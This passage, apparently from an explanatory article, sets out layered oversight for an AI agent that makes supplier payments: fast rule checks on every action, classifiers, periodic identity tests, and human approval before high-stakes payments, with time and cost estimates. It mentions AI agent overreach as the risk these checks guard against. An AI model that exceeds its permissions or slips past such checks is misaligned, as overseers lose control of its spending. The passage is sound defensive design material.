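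*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeatedly approving actions and relying on automated review they can't inspect.

### Matching each check to the moment

Rule checks take milliseconds at most, so they can run on every action and stop a single bad payment before it happens. For the accounts agent, they would cover the token's key, the payee, the amount, the supplier's status and the remaining budget. A classifier can examine the actions that the rules don't settle.

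Identity tests such as AgentProv and CertClaim are suited to periodic use. The company could run one a few times a day or a few times an hour, depending on how much it could lose. It should also run one after an event that makes a change more likely, such as an update to the provider's service.

The slower or more expensive checks belong just before high-stakes steps. Suppose one in thirty of the accounts agent's actions is a payment, which comes to 60 payments an hour. If the finance manager spent 33 seconds approving each one, approvals would take more than half of the manager's time. If the manager reviewed only payments over the agent's limit, and there were three of those an hour, approvals would take less than two minutes of each hour. CAPTA's questions would cost between $2.80 and $8.40 an hour for all 60 payments, but at most $0.42 for those three. The harness could also require a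 fresh attestation before each of the three.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with automatic approval on. There is good reason to keep these reviews rare, since testers in Anthropic's own experiment were paying little attention after 50 prompts.
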